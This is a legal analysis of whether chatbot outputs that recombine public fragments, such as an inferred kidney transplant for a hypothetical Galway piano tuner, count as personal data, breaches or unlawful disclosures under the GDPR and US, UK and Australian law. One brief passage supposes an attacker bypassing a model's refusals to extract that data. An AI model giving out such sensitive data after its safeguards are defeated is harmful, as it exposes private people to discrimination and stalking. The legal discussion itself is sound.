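The Court addressed this in 2025 in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board, the EU body that deals with failing banks, had invited former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular Español to comment on a decision about compensation. It sent some of the comments to the accounting firm Deloitte with pseudonyms in place of names, and several people complained that it hadn't told them. According to the Court's press release, *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data* (2025),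 pseudonymized data isn't always personal data for everyone, because a recipient may have no way to identify the people concerned. The relevant viewpoint depends on the circumstances. For the duty to inform people, it is the controller's viewpoint when it collects the data, so the Board should have told the commenters about the transfer whether or not Deloitte could identify them.

For a reader in Lisbon who has never heard of the hall, then, the race report may not be personal data about Ruth. A developer who has all three pages would find that harder to argue. The GDPR only counts means that somebody is reasonably likely to use, so the developer could object that nobody at the company would search trillions of words to identify one runner. But the agent that Chen and colleagues built compiled detailed profiles within minutes, and a company can't easily call the effort disproportionate if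 its own product will do the work for any subscriber.

The difficulty affects only the fragments. Once the chatbot writes that Ruth Aldermoor, a piano tuner in Galway, has had a kidney transplant, any reader can identify her.

### Which rights apply, and how well they work

If inferred data is personal data, most of the GDPR's rights apply to it. People can ask for a copy, have errors corrected, object to the processing and in some circumstances have the data erased. They can also ask where the company got the data, although the company may not know if the model produced the fact by combining others.

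The exception is the right to data portability. It lets people take their data to another company in a machine-readable format, but it covers only data they "provided", and only if the first company was relying on their consent or on a contract with them. In 2017 guidance, European regulators interpreted "provided" to include data that a company observes, such as the heart rate recorded by a fitness tracker, but not anything the company derives from it, such as an assessment of the user's health. This makes sense for a right meant to help customers switch services, because a company that had to hand over its analysis would be helping its competitors. The limit matters little to Ruth, since she gave the chatbot company nothing and doesn't want to move the sentence about her kidney to another service.

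In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued that the other rights are also weak in practice, and called inferences "economy class" personal data. They argued partly that the rights deal much better with the data that goes into an analysis than with the conclusions drawn from it. People can correct a wrong address, but in *YS* and *Nowak* the Court did not treat data protection law as a way to challenge someone's assessment of them. Many inferences are also impossible to verify. No one can show that they aren't "likely to default next year", and a company may refuse to explain the prediction because its methods are a trade secret.

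They proposed a new right covering inferences that are risky for the person and hard to verify. A company would have to explain in advance why the data is an acceptable basis for the inference, why it needs the inference and how reliable its method is. People could then challenge unreasonable inferences.

Their article came out before *OT*, which protected deduced facts about health or sexuality more firmly than they had expected. Their point about verification also applies less to Ruth, because she can prove whether she has had a transplant. It would apply fully if the chatbot predicted that she will need a second one. Their proposal is also weaker in her case because it assumes that a company decides to draw an inference for a purpose it could explain, such as pricing insurance. The chatbot company didn't decide to find out about Ruth's kidneys, and it had no reason to write a justification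 before a stranger typed in her name.

### Whether the model itself contains personal data

The chatbot's answer lasts a few seconds, but the model's weights may stay in use for years, and the developer may sell or publish them. If the weights contain Ruth's personal data, anyone who stores or copies the model is processing that data. Otherwise, the GDPR applies only to the training, which everyone agrees is covered, and to what people type in and what comes out.

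In September 2024 Ireland's regulator asked the European Data Protection Board whether a model trained on personal data is always anonymous after training. The Board replied that it is not always anonymous. A model built to supply information about people in its training data, such as one fine-tuned on recordings of somebody's voice to imitate it, can never be anonymous. Other models may still have "absorbed" personal data, which remains in the weights in mathematical form. The Board wrote that people may be able to extract "accurate or inaccurate (because statistically inferred) personal data" from these weights.

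It therefore wants regulators to look for evidence of two things before they accept that a model is anonymous. With reasonable means, nobody should be able to extract personal data related to the training data. And no output should relate to the people whose data the developer used for training. The chance of either must be insignificant for every one of those people. (The Opinion also lists the kinds of testing that a developer can offer as proof.)

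It is close to impossible for a general-purpose chatbot to meet this condition. The audit by Staufer and Morehouse showed that GPT-4o and GPT-5 can reproduce many famous people's birth dates, and a model that can reliably reproduce even one doesn't meet it. But because this evidence concerns other people, Ruth could win the argument that a model isn't anonymous without showing that it has learned anything about her.

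Hamburg's data protection authority had taken the opposite view five months earlier, in its discussion paper *Large Language Models and Personal Data*. In its view, the word pieces a model works with are too small to carry information about a person, and the mathematical relationships between them don't identify anyone the way an IP address can. It argued that a correct answer doesn't prove the model stored it, because the model might have produced it by chance. It also doubted that known methods for extracting training text count as means that people are reasonably likely to use. It concluded that storing a model is not processing personal data, so people can exercise their rights over a chatbot's inputs and outputs but not over the model.

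The argument about word pieces is weak, because a hospital's database contains personal data even though a single letter in it reveals nothing about a patient. The question is whether someone can get the information out. Hamburg was right that one correct answer proves little, and in the audit by Staufer and Morehouse, guessing explained most of GPT-4o's success with ordinary people. But the *Hubble* models learned personal details from paraphrases, so a model can hold a fact about someone without holding any particular text. Hamburg's view may often be close to the truth for private people who appear on three web pages, but it is wrong as a general claim about language models.

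The French regulator, the CNIL, adopted the Board's approach in guidance from July 2025 and made it more practical. It expects developers who train a model on personal data to test whether people can get that data back out, and to document the results. If the likelihood of extracting the data is insignificant, the model falls outside the GDPR. A company that builds a chatbot on a model containing personal data can also argue that the finished system falls outside the GDPR if its safeguards reliably stop users from obtaining the data. But a filter that compares answers with training text would let the sentence about the transplant through.

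Stout (2026) reaches a conclusion like Hamburg's on different grounds. The paper, *LLMs Are Not Databases*, was written for the International Center for Law and Economics, a US policy institute. It focuses on memorized data and cites recent evaluations in which leading models reproduced about 1–4% of test passages. Stout argues from these results that models don't resemble stores of personal records, and warns that if regulators treat a model's inferences or inventions as evidence of leaked data, developers will restrict useful abilities to avoid liability for information they never held.

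Stout has a point that a false statement is poor evidence that a model contains someone's data. Stout also concedes that a privacy risk doesn't require copying, and that harm depends on whether information about identifiable people comes out in any form, including paraphrase. This concession matters more than the paper suggests. Stout's categories are copied text, fabricated statements, and a mix of public information about a real person with false claims. Recombined personal data fits none of these, because it is neither a copy nor false.

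### Three answers that divide the positions

Three answers illustrate the differences. The first is about Ruth's transplant, which the model pieced together from its training pages. The second is that she was brought up Catholic, which the model guessed from base rates. The third is about Oisín, an invented apprentice of Ruth's who appears nowhere in the training data. A customer pastes three of Oisín's emails into a chatbot and asks what he is like, and the chatbot answers that he is probably dyslexic.

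The table shows whether each answer would count as evidence that the model contains personal data.

| Position | Ruth's transplant | Ruth's religion | Oisín's dyslexia |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDPB | Yes, if a realistic question brings it out | Yes on a literal reading | No |
| Hamburg | No | No | No |
| Stout | No, because it doesn't copy any text | No | No |

The Board's test works well for the sentence about the transplant. The second condition concerns outputs that relate to people in the training data, and Ruth is one of them, so it doesn't matter that no page contains the sentence. The result would be different if the chatbot had found the pages through a web search, because its answer would then not be evidence about the model's weights.

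The guess about her religion shows a flaw in the test's wording. Ruth is in the training data because of the hall's staff page, and the guess relates to her. Read literally, the test means that a model isn't anonymous if it makes a guess about Ruth that it would make about anybody in Galway. The Board can hardly have meant this, because it also recommends differential privacy as a way to make models anonymous, and a model trained that way would still guess that Ruth was brought up Catholic. A better test would count an answer only if the model would have been much less likely to give it without that person's data. This is the counterfactual comparison again, and if regulators adopted it, Hamburg's concern about lucky answers would largely disappear.

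Oisín's case shows that a model's output can be personal data even if the model itself is anonymous. The EDPB notes that developers often design models to draw conclusions about people who weren't in the training data, and such conclusions don't count against a model's anonymity. But the statement about Oisín names him and describes his health, so it is personal data under *Nowak* and sensitive data under *OT*. The EDPB accepts that the GDPR applies to personal data that a company handles while running an anonymous model.

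Hamburg agrees that outputs can contain personal data, so Ruth has much the same case under either regulator if she complains about a single answer. The guess about her religion discloses nothing under differential privacy, but it is also personal data because it is a statement about her, and the legal definition doesn't depend on where the statement came from.

*EDPS v SRB* could complicate the dispute about models. The Board's Opinion, which predates the ruling, covers what the controller "or another person" could extract. A small company that runs a downloaded model on its own computers might now rely on the ruling to argue that the weights aren't personal data in its hands, since it has neither the training data nor the skill to extract anything. That argument would be hard to maintain if the company could extract personal data just by asking the model a question in plain English.

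### Statements that the model made up

Jansen and Meyerdierks (2026), in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, ask whether every false statement that a model generates about an identifiable person is personal data. They observe that many lawyers go straight to whether the statement breaks the GDPR's rule that personal data must be accurate. They argue that the first question is harder, and that its answer depends on whether the statement appears fictional or factual.

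Their main example is a Norwegian man who, according to ChatGPT, had been convicted of murdering two of his children. The answer gave his full name and details that resembled his real life. The campaign group NOYB complained to Norway's regulator in March 2025, and Ireland's regulator is now handling the case.

A false statement about a person that appears factual is surely personal data. European regulators wrote in 2007 that information doesn't have to be true or proven to qualify. The right to correction would make little sense otherwise, because people could use it only on data that was already correct. The claim that Ruth trained in Vienna is therefore her personal data, even though the model has no source for it. A company that called the claim a hallucination would be admitting that the claim is inaccurate, which would strengthen her case for correction.

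Fiction about real people is harder to classify. If someone asks for a story in which Ruth Aldermoor of Galway is a jewel thief, no sensible reader learns anything about her from it. Whether a text appears factual is a reasonable way to separate this story from the Norwegian case, but the same text can appear fictional to the user who asked for it and factual to someone who later sees a screenshot. A second problem is that the GDPR requires EU countries to make exemptions for artistic and literary expression, which suggests that creative works about real people would otherwise be covered.

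Sometimes it isn't clear whether a generated statement is about a real person. If a user asks for a fictional dentist and the model happens to use a real dentist's name, the name alone probably doesn't identify the real dentist. In the Norwegian case, the surrounding details made it clear that the statement was about a real person.

### California, the United Kingdom and Australia

US federal law has no general equivalent of the GDPR's definition of personal data. As Stout explains, it regulates particular organizations and uses. HIPAA, the health privacy law, covers hospitals, insurers and the companies that work for them. If Ruth lived in Ohio, HIPAA would usually not apply to a chatbot company that had inferred her transplant from web pages.

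California's privacy statute is closer to Europe's approach, because it lists inferences as personal information if a business draws them to create a profile of a consumer. In March 2022 the state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, issued an opinion that consumers can ask to see the inferences a business holds about them, including those it generated internally. This applies whether the business got the underlying information from the consumer, a broker or a public source. A business isn't profiling a consumer if it uses an inference once and deletes it, as when it works out a full postal code to deliver a parcel. The opinion isn't binding on courts, but they usually take such opinions seriously.

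The dossiers that Chen and colleagues' agent compiled would clearly be profiles under this rule. A single answer about a transplant might not be, but it could still qualify under the broader part of the definition, which covers information that describes a particular consumer. But since 2023 the statute has excluded a wide range of information that is lawfully available to the public. Each of the three pages about Ruth would probably fall within the exclusion. The transplant should not, since no page states it, but a company could reasonably argue that it had only read public pages.

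California has also answered the question that divides Hamburg and the Board. Under a 2024 amendment, AB 1008, personal information can exist in various formats, including "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information". Stout's paper discusses California at length and concludes that its law doesn't treat a model's weights themselves as personal information, but never mentions this amendment. The amendment still leaves some questions open. A chatbot with web search can output facts about almost anyone with a web page, and it would be odd to conclude that all those people's data exists inside it. The amendment also refers to systems, not models, so a developer could argue that it doesn't cover a file of weights alone.

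The United Kingdom kept the GDPR's definition of personal data after leaving the EU. An earlier government had planned to narrow it by limiting when a person counts as identifiable, but the data protection law Parliament passed in 2025 left that change out. The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has said since 2020 that AI models can contain personal data. It repeated this in December 2024 in response to developers who say their models don't store any.

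The ICO's guidance treats an inference as sensitive data if somebody can draw it with reasonable certainty. An educated guess generally doesn't qualify unless an organization uses it to treat people differently. Under this approach, the transplant would be sensitive data, while the guess that Ruth was brought up Catholic would be ordinary personal data, at least until an employer acted on it. This is better than treating both answers alike, but it requires the company to know how certain the model's inference was. A chatbot may present both as plain facts.

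Australia has the clearest rule on generated statements. Its Privacy Act defines personal information as information or an opinion about an identifiable individual, whether true or not. In October 2024 guidance on AI, the Australian regulator said this includes inferred, incorrect and artificially generated information, such as hallucinations. The guidance also treats generating personal information as collecting it. Because Australian organizations generally need consent to collect health information, a company subject to the Act could break the law as soon as its chatbot infers that someone has had a transplant. The guidance is not a court ruling, but it avoids the European argument over what a model contains, because the company's duties begin when it produces the statement.

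### The proposal to change Europe's definition

In November 2025 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed changing the GDPR's definition of personal data as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Information would not be personal data for an organization that has no means reasonably likely to identify the person, even if someone else could identify them. If the organization passed the information to someone who could identify the person by checking it against other data, it would become personal data only for that recipient. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) includes the Commission's explanation of the change.

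The Commission presented this as a clarification of existing case law. *EDPS v SRB* offers some support for that, but the Court had also held that whose viewpoint counts depends on the situation, and the proposal would have turned one part of its reasoning into a general rule. The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor opposed it. According to IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*, they objected that a definition should explain what personal data is instead of what it is not, and they didn't want the Commission to decide by itself when pseudonymized data stops being personal.

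The national governments, which meet in the Council of the EU, sided with the regulators. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that they had resisted the change since February 2026 and kept the current definition in the negotiating position they announced in October. They added rules on pseudonymization instead. According to a Council note, a draft article would move parts of the GDPR's introductory text on identifiability into the binding articles and have the Board explain when pseudonymization is effective.

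Supporters of the Commission's version were disappointed. *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), a post on Truth on the Market, the blog of the institute that published Stout's paper, complained that the Commission's approach survived only in the draft's introductory text. It argued that the body that enforces a law shouldn't define its scope alone. That is a fair concern about the Board's role, although the CJEU can overrule the Board.

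The Commission's version would not have changed the status of a chatbot answer that names Ruth, because anyone who reads it can identify her. It could have changed the status of fragments such as the race report. A company that collected local news and sold it to AI developers could have argued that it could not identify the unnamed runner, and that the report became personal data only for a developer who also had the staff page. If that argument had succeeded, Ruth would have had no rights against the company.

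The Council's position isn't law. The Council still has to negotiate with the European Parliament, where the opposing camps were far apart in early October, as Stroebele Romero (2026) found in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*. Parliament is likely to settle its position in February 2027, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), and talks can't begin until it does. The definition from 2016 remains in force until the two sides agree on a text.

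## Whether such an output is a data breach, an unlawful disclosure or neither

If the sentence about Ruth's transplant is her personal data, the company that runs the chatbot has to handle it lawfully. When a stranger simply asks about Ruth and the chatbot answers, the company has probably violated the GDPR, but it probably hasn't had a personal data breach, the kind of event that can start the 72-hour deadline for telling a regulator.

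### What makes something a breach

Article 4(12) of the GDPR defines a personal data breach as a security failure that leads to the destruction, loss or alteration of personal data being transmitted, stored or otherwise processed, or to unauthorized disclosure of or access to that data.

The personal data requirement is the easiest to meet, even though a company could object that it can't have leaked a sentence that didn't exist until the model generated it. Generating a statement about someone is a form of processing, and the developer also had all three pages when it trained the model.

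It is less clear whether the answer is an unauthorized disclosure. The company lets any subscriber ask questions, so in a sense it has authorized the stranger to receive the answer, although Ruth hasn't. According to the EDPB's *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023), unauthorized or unlawful processing can include disclosure to people who aren't authorized to receive the data, or "any other form of processing which violates the GDPR". Ruth's lawyer could quote this phrase to argue that every unlawful answer is a breach, but the Board adds that a breach is a type of security incident. Without that limit, a company could have to report a badly written privacy notice to the regulator within 72 hours.

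The question is mostly about security. The GDPR requires companies to protect data with measures that suit the risk. The Board notes that a security incident doesn't need an outside attacker, because a company's own processing can also violate security principles. However, a harmful result isn't enough to make something a breach. For example, doctors can't read a hospital's records when either a power failure or planned maintenance takes them offline, but the power failure may be a breach while the maintenance isn't.

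### Ordinary questions, attacks and web searches

When a stranger types Ruth's name and the chatbot replies, the product is working as the company designed it. Nobody has broken in, and the answer has gone to the person who asked for it, so this looks more like the planned maintenance than the power failure.

The argument is weaker if the company had a safeguard that should have stopped the answer. OpenAI told Italy's data protection authority in 2023 that it had trained its models to refuse requests for private or sensitive information, except about public figures. If ChatGPT told a stranger about Ruth's transplant anyway, that safeguard would have failed. Whether this is a failure of security should depend on what the company uses the safeguard for. France's regulator allows a company to cite its safeguards to argue that its chatbot falls outside the GDPR. A company that does this is relying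 on them to keep personal data from getting out, so it can hardly deny that security has failed when they don't work. If the refusals are only meant to make the chatbot more polite, the case for a breach is much weaker.

An attacker might get the same sentence with a prompt designed to defeat the model's refusals. This is more likely to be a breach, because the attacker has deliberately bypassed a protective measure to reach personal data. By this test, however, a security researcher who tricks the model is more likely to cause a breach than a stalker who pays for a subscription and asks a plain question, even though the stalker may do Ruth far more harm.

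If the chatbot assembles the answer from public web pages, the company has even less to secure, because anyone can open the hall's page, the newspaper report and the hospital's page. But if the hospital had put a list of patients online by mistake, it would have had a breach, whether or not a chatbot ever found the list.

Recombined personal data would most clearly be a breach if a fragment came from somewhere private. Suppose Ruth's neighbor mentions the Thursday clinic in his own chats, and a fault lets the chatbot use those chats when it answers other people. The answer might not repeat his words, but it would still reveal what he wrote. This risk grows as people connect chatbots to their email. In its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), Ireland's Data Protection Commission warned that people writing to someone who uses such an agent are unlikely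 to know that it may read their messages.

### When the 72 hours would begin

The deadline runs from when the controller becomes aware of the breach. The EDPB interprets this as having a reasonable degree of certainty that a security incident has compromised personal data. If Ruth sent the company a screenshot, the company could investigate briefly before the deadline started to run. It couldn't delay that investigation, because a controller that fails to act promptly on a warning may violate the notice rule.

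This investigation could be difficult. The Board gives the example of a lost, unencrypted USB key. The company may never find out whether anyone read the files, but it has to report the loss because it knows the key is missing. When a chatbot gives out personal data, nothing is missing, and the company may be unable to tell whether the data came from the model's training, the web or another user's conversation. The legal result depends on which it was.

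Once the company is aware of a breach, it must notify the regulator unless a risk to people is unlikely. It can send an incomplete notice and add details later. If the risk is high, the company must also tell Ruth. A stranger's knowledge of her transplant could lead to discrimination, one of the harms the EDPB lists. Failing to notify can lead to a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Even if the company concludes that it doesn't have to notify anyone, it must keep a record of the breach, according to a 2025 EDPB summary.

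The Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus would relax these rules. It would require notice to the regulator only if a breach is likely to create a high risk, and would extend the deadline from the current 72 hours to 96. It would also create a single reporting point for cybersecurity and data incidents, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. A breach that exposed Ruth's medical history might still meet the higher threshold, but one that exposed only a phone number often wouldn't.

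### Italy's decision against OpenAI

In *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), Italy's regulator, Garante Privacy, dealt with both a security failure and false answers, but applied the breach rules only to the security failure. On March 20, 2023, errors in OpenAI's code sent copies of some users' prompts and answers to other users, who could see parts of strangers' chats for about nine hours. The fault may also have exposed names, email addresses and the last four digits of payment cards. It affected 1.2% of the paying subscribers who were active at the time, including up to 440 people in Italy.

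OpenAI reported the fault as a breach to Ireland's regulator within 72 hours and assumed that Ireland would tell the other regulators. Companies with a base in the EU deal mainly with one lead regulator, but OpenAI didn't have a base there yet. Italy's regulator, the Garante, therefore held that OpenAI should have notified the regulator of every country where the fault affected people.

The Garante had also accused OpenAI of violating the GDPR's accuracy rule because ChatGPT gave false answers about people, but it did not describe those answers as security breaches. It considered the inaccuracy an ongoing problem and passed the matter to Ireland, where OpenAI's European base had gained formal recognition on February 15, 2024. It fined OpenAI €15 million in total for violations it considered complete before that date. These were steps OpenAI had taken late or not at all, including its failure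 to give notice of a breach.

A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025, on condition that OpenAI guaranteed the full amount, and annulled the whole decision on March 18, 2026. The court held that the Garante should have transferred the entire case to Ireland once OpenAI had its base there (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). The Garante had argued that it could still punish violations that were already over, but the judge found no legal basis for treating those violations differently. The judge did not examine OpenAI's other nine grounds of appeal, so the judgment doesn't settle whether OpenAI should have notified Italy.

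Christakis and Monga, in *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026), find the court's reasoning on jurisdiction unpersuasive and warn of a gap in enforcement when a company launches a product. They have a point, since a company could launch a chatbot across Europe and choose its lead regulator while investigations are under way. But the violations remain unlawful after the case moves to Dublin, and the Irish regulator can still pursue them. The Garante's distinction between a fault that exposes chats and a model that gives false answers is still a useful example, but it has no force as a precedent.

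### Answers that are unlawful without being breaches

A company needs a legal basis for everything it does with personal data. AI developers usually rely on "legitimate interests", which must outweigh the interests of the people whose data they use. The Garante found that OpenAI couldn't show it had chosen any basis for training before it launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Even a developer that had documented its basis would have trouble justifying the answer about Ruth, because telling a stranger about her kidney does little for the developer and could harm her a good deal.

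Belgium's regulator examined this balance in the case of a company whose app lets users create personalized chatbots. According to the Autorité de protection des données' *L’APD ordonnne à une application «Chatbot» de se conformer au RGPD*, published on November 17, 2026, the company had trained its models on users' conversations. The regulator accepted legitimate interests as a basis for using ordinary conversations, partly because people who use a chatbot can reasonably expect this. It required explicit consent for sensitive data, such as remarks about health, and the company didn't have that consent. The company has four months to comply or pay up to €2,000 a day, and it can still appeal.

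The order is about what users type about themselves, not answers about other people, and it doesn't apply the breach rules. But its reasoning would help Ruth. She never used the chatbot, so she had less reason than a user to expect it to process her data. Her strongest argument is that the answer reveals her health, so a legitimate interest wouldn't be enough even if the company had one. The company would need one of the narrow exceptions for sensitive data, and she has neither consented nor deliberately made the transplant public.

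She could also argue that the company used her data for an unexpected purpose. Under the GDPR, an organization that collects data for one purpose may not use it for an incompatible one. This comes close to contextual integrity, because the hall put her name on its staff page to tell people who looks after the pianos, not to help identify a patient. But the developer can reply that it collected the page itself to train a model, so its purpose hasn't changed. The argument works better for private messages. The Data Protection Commission says that several companies planned to train models on messages their agents could reach, and dropped the plans after the Commission told them such training would violate the GDPR.

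### A false murder conviction

The best-known complaint about a chatbot's answer is about accuracy. NOYB made it in March 2025 for Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian man who had asked ChatGPT who he was, and it is now with Ireland's regulator. According to Euronews (2025), ChatGPT answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. The conviction was invented, but the answer correctly gave the number and sex of his children and the name of his home town.

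Irish Legal News' *GDPR complaint after ChatGPT accuses man of murdering children* explains that Hjalmar Holmen's complaint relies on the GDPR's rule that personal data must be accurate. He also wants the regulator to fine OpenAI. In the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*, he worries about readers who think "there is no smoke without fire".

The true details make the rest easier to believe, but their source is unknown. According to a TechCrunch article quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, NOYB couldn't determine why ChatGPT produced this story. The details about the family may have come from one page, from several, or partly from guesswork, so the case is not proof of recombination.

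It would be difficult to call this a personal data breach. An "alteration" of data can be a breach, and the model mixed true facts with a false one. But the EDPB's examples are of data that someone has corrupted or left incomplete, and nothing suggests that anyone tampered with OpenAI's records. This answer also disclosed nothing to an outsider, because Hjalmar Holmen was asking about himself. His complaint is that the company processes false data about him and that anyone else might have received the same answer.

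OpenAI's general defense to complaints about accuracy, which it used in the Italian case, is that it warns users that ChatGPT makes mistakes and that no language model can be completely accurate. According to the Garante's decision, a European task force on ChatGPT responded in 2024 by accepting that developers train models to produce language, not necessarily facts. But the task force thought people were likely to take the answers as accurate, and it concluded that warnings help with transparency but don't excuse the company from the accuracy rule. That seems right when a user has asked a factual question about a named person, because a small notice on the screen does little for someone whose neighbors have read that he is a murderer.

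Ruth can't use the accuracy rule to complain about the answer that mentions her transplant, because that answer is true. The rule would help her with the false statement that she trained in Vienna, which does her much less harm. Eliminating every false statement about people would therefore give a developer no defense to her strongest claim, which is about sensitive data.

### Who has to answer for it

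The GDPR places most duties on the controller. A developer that runs its own chatbot is normally the controller for both the training and the answers. Responsibility is more complicated when, for example, a theater uses another company's model for a chatbot that sells tickets on its website. The theater decides why the chatbot is there, so it is likely to be a controller for the conversations. The supplier may be only a processor, a company that handles data on the theater's instructions, but it remains responsible for having trained the model.

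If the chatbot tells a customer about Ruth's kidney, the theater can't dismiss her complaint just because the supplier built the model, though it has no way to find out which pages the model was trained on. If the cause is a security failure at the supplier, the EDPB says the supplier must inform the theater without undue delay and doesn't have to assess the risk first. The theater's 72 hours start when it receives that message. If the two companies are joint controllers, meaning they decide together why and how to process the data, they have to agree on which will notify the regulator.

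The person who asks the question often has no duties under the GDPR, because it doesn't apply to purely personal activities. A neighbor who asks about Ruth out of curiosity is probably exempt, but he would probably lose the exemption if he posted the answer on a public website. An employer who asked the same question before hiring her would not be exempt.

A recent ruling makes it harder for companies to blame others for what their services publish. In 2018 an unknown person placed an advertisement on a Romanian online marketplace suggesting that a woman offered sexual services. According to Inside Privacy, it included her photographs and phone number. The operator, Russmedia, removed it within an hour of her request. In December 2025 the EU's highest court nevertheless held that Russmedia was responsible for the personal data in the advertisement.

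The judgment requires the operator to identify advertisements containing sensitive data before publishing them, and to verify that the advertiser is the person described or has that person's explicit consent, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Data protection* (2025). If neither is true, the operator must refuse to publish the advertisement unless another exception applies, as PwC's *ECJ* explains. The operator can't avoid these duties by relying on the EU rule that protects companies from liability for material they merely host.

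A chatbot company seems to have a weaker excuse than Russmedia, since its own system, not a customer, wrote the sentence about Ruth. If a marketplace has to look for sensitive data in other people's text, it is hard to see why a chatbot company shouldn't have to look for it in text that its own model generates. Such a check would also be useful against recombination, because it would examine what the answer reveals about a named person, regardless of whether the same words appeared in the training data.

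But an advertisement is visible to everybody, while a chatbot's answer goes to one person. A marketplace can also hold an advertisement back until the advertiser proves consent. A chatbot has to answer within seconds, and the user usually can't prove that Ruth has agreed. If the chatbot company had the same duty as the marketplace, it would in practice have to block nearly all health information about private individuals, including information that a relative or a paramedic might need. Woods (2025) notes that some commentators question how far the judgment applies beyond its facts. The judgment supports the view that chatbot companies are responsible for their chatbots' answers, but it doesn't establish that they must screen each answer in advance.

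### Breach laws in the United States

American breach laws are narrower in most respects. Every state has one, and they generally list the types of data they cover. California's list combines a person's name with items such as a Social Security number, a bank account number with its access code, or medical information. Ruth's transplant would therefore be on the list if she lived in California, but not if she lived in Ohio, whose list leaves out medical information. Neither list includes a name with an ordinary phone number, so the calls to the bus driver would not count under either state's law.

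California also requires an "unauthorized acquisition" of computerized data that compromises the security, confidentiality or integrity of personal information a business maintains. A stranger who asks an ordinary question and gets an answer hasn't acquired anything without authorization. Even an attacker's acquisition might fall outside the definition, because the company could argue that it maintained three public web pages and no record of a transplant. That argument is stronger in California than under the GDPR, which covers data that a company "otherwise processed". Some states, including New York and Florida, also count unauthorized access, but an ordinary answer wouldn't be a breach there either.

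Since January 2026, California has required businesses to notify the people affected within 30 days of discovering a breach. Ohio allows 45 days and requires notice only if the incident creates a material risk of identity theft or other fraud. A stranger who learns about Ruth's kidney may embarrass her or cause her to lose work without trying to steal her identity.

Under the federal Health Breach Notification Rule, sharing data without permission can be a breach, even if no one broke in to get it. The rule covers companies that keep personal health records for consumers but aren't subject to HIPAA. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission applied it to GoodRx, a prescription discount company that had deliberately shared users' health information with advertisers without their permission. The Commission treated the sharing as a breach that required notice. A company whose health app disclosed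 Ruth's record through its chatbot could face the same claim. The operator of a general chatbot that inferred her transplant from three web pages probably couldn't, because it doesn't keep a health record for her.

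## Erasure and correction when no single record exists

Ruth probably cares more about what the chatbot tells the next person who types her name than about whether the company notifies a regulator. The GDPR's rights to erasure, correction and objection are fairly easy to apply to a customer file, but they are harder to apply to a model that assembles the sentence about her kidney only when somebody asks. The closest precedents concern search engines, which also connect information that other people published.

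### What a search for a name adds

In 1998 the Barcelona newspaper *La Vanguardia* printed two notices of a property auction to recover Mario Costeja González's social security debts. Twelve years later, a Google search for his name still led to them. Spain's regulator let the newspaper keep the notices online, because a ministry had ordered it to print them, but told Google to remove the links from its results. The dispute reached the CJEU, which held in *Google Spain SL v Agencia Espanola de Proteccion de Datos* (2014) that a search engine may have to remove links from the results for a person's name even if the pages are lawful and stay online.

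In Google Spain, the Court of Justice of the European Union reasoned that anyone who searches for a name gets a "structured overview" of that person, made up of details that would otherwise be very hard to connect. The court treated this as an intrusion separate from anything the publishers had done. The search engine's commercial interest couldn't justify the intrusion, and the person's rights would usually outweigh the public's interest in finding the information, unless the person had a role in public life.

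Much of this applies to Ruth. The chatbot company can't defend itself by pointing out that the hall, the newspaper and the hospital all published their pages lawfully, because that defense didn't work for Google. Her case is stronger in one respect, because connecting the pages produced the sensitive fact instead of just making it easier to find.

The remedy is harder to apply to a chatbot. Google could remove two links from the results for one name, and a historian could still find the notices by searching for the auction. A chatbot with web search could do something similar by ignoring certain pages when a question contains Ruth's name, but that wouldn't stop an agent that searches for the hall's piano tuner instead. When the model answers from its weights, there is no list of links to edit, and the company may not know which pages contributed. The Court could weigh the public's interest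 in two particular notices, but a chatbot provides no fixed text to assess, since it may mention the transplant in one answer and leave it out of the next.

In *GC and Others* (2019), the Court applied the prohibition on processing sensitive data to search engines, but required them to check a page only when someone asks. Its reason was that a search engine refers people to pages that others wrote. A chatbot writes its own sentences, so a chatbot company has a weaker claim to the same treatment. In *Google v CNIL*, decided the same day, the Court held that EU law doesn't require a search engine to remove links for users worldwide. A filter can be limited to users in the EU, but a change to the model's weights affects everyone who uses that version.

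### Erasure, objection and correction

Under the GDPR, Ruth can demand that a company erase her data if it processed the data unlawfully, no longer needs it, or has no overriding reason to keep using it after she objects. The company normally has a month to respond, plus two more if the request is complex. It can refuse if it needs the data for freedom of expression and information, a legal obligation, certain research or a legal claim. The newspaper could probably rely on freedom of expression to keep its report. The developer would have a much weaker argument, because Ruth is a piano tuner and the public has little need to know about her kidney.

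The right to object may suit Ruth better, because objecting to a use of data doesn't depend on finding a record. It applies when a company relies on legitimate interests, as AI developers usually do. Ruth would give reasons relating to her situation, and the company would have to stop that use unless it could show compelling reasons that override hers.

A company that can't identify the person making a request may be exempt from most of these duties until that person supplies more information. A developer that can't locate a fact about Ruth among billions of weights has a weak claim to this exception, because it can still identify her as soon as its chatbot prints her name. The exception fits the newspaper report better, since the company has no reason to know whom the report describes. To have the report removed, Ruth would have to tell the company that she is the runner, which would confirm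 the connection she wants erased.

Correction is for false statements, such as the claim that she trained in Vienna. In *TU and RE v Google* (2022), two managers of a group of investment companies asked Google to stop linking to articles that they said contained false claims about them. The CJEU held that a person making such a request must show that the information, or more than a minor part of it, is manifestly inaccurate. They need to provide only the evidence they can reasonably be expected to find, and they don't have to win a case against the publisher first. If the evidence isn't clear enough, the search engine can refuse, and the person can then go to a regulator or a court.

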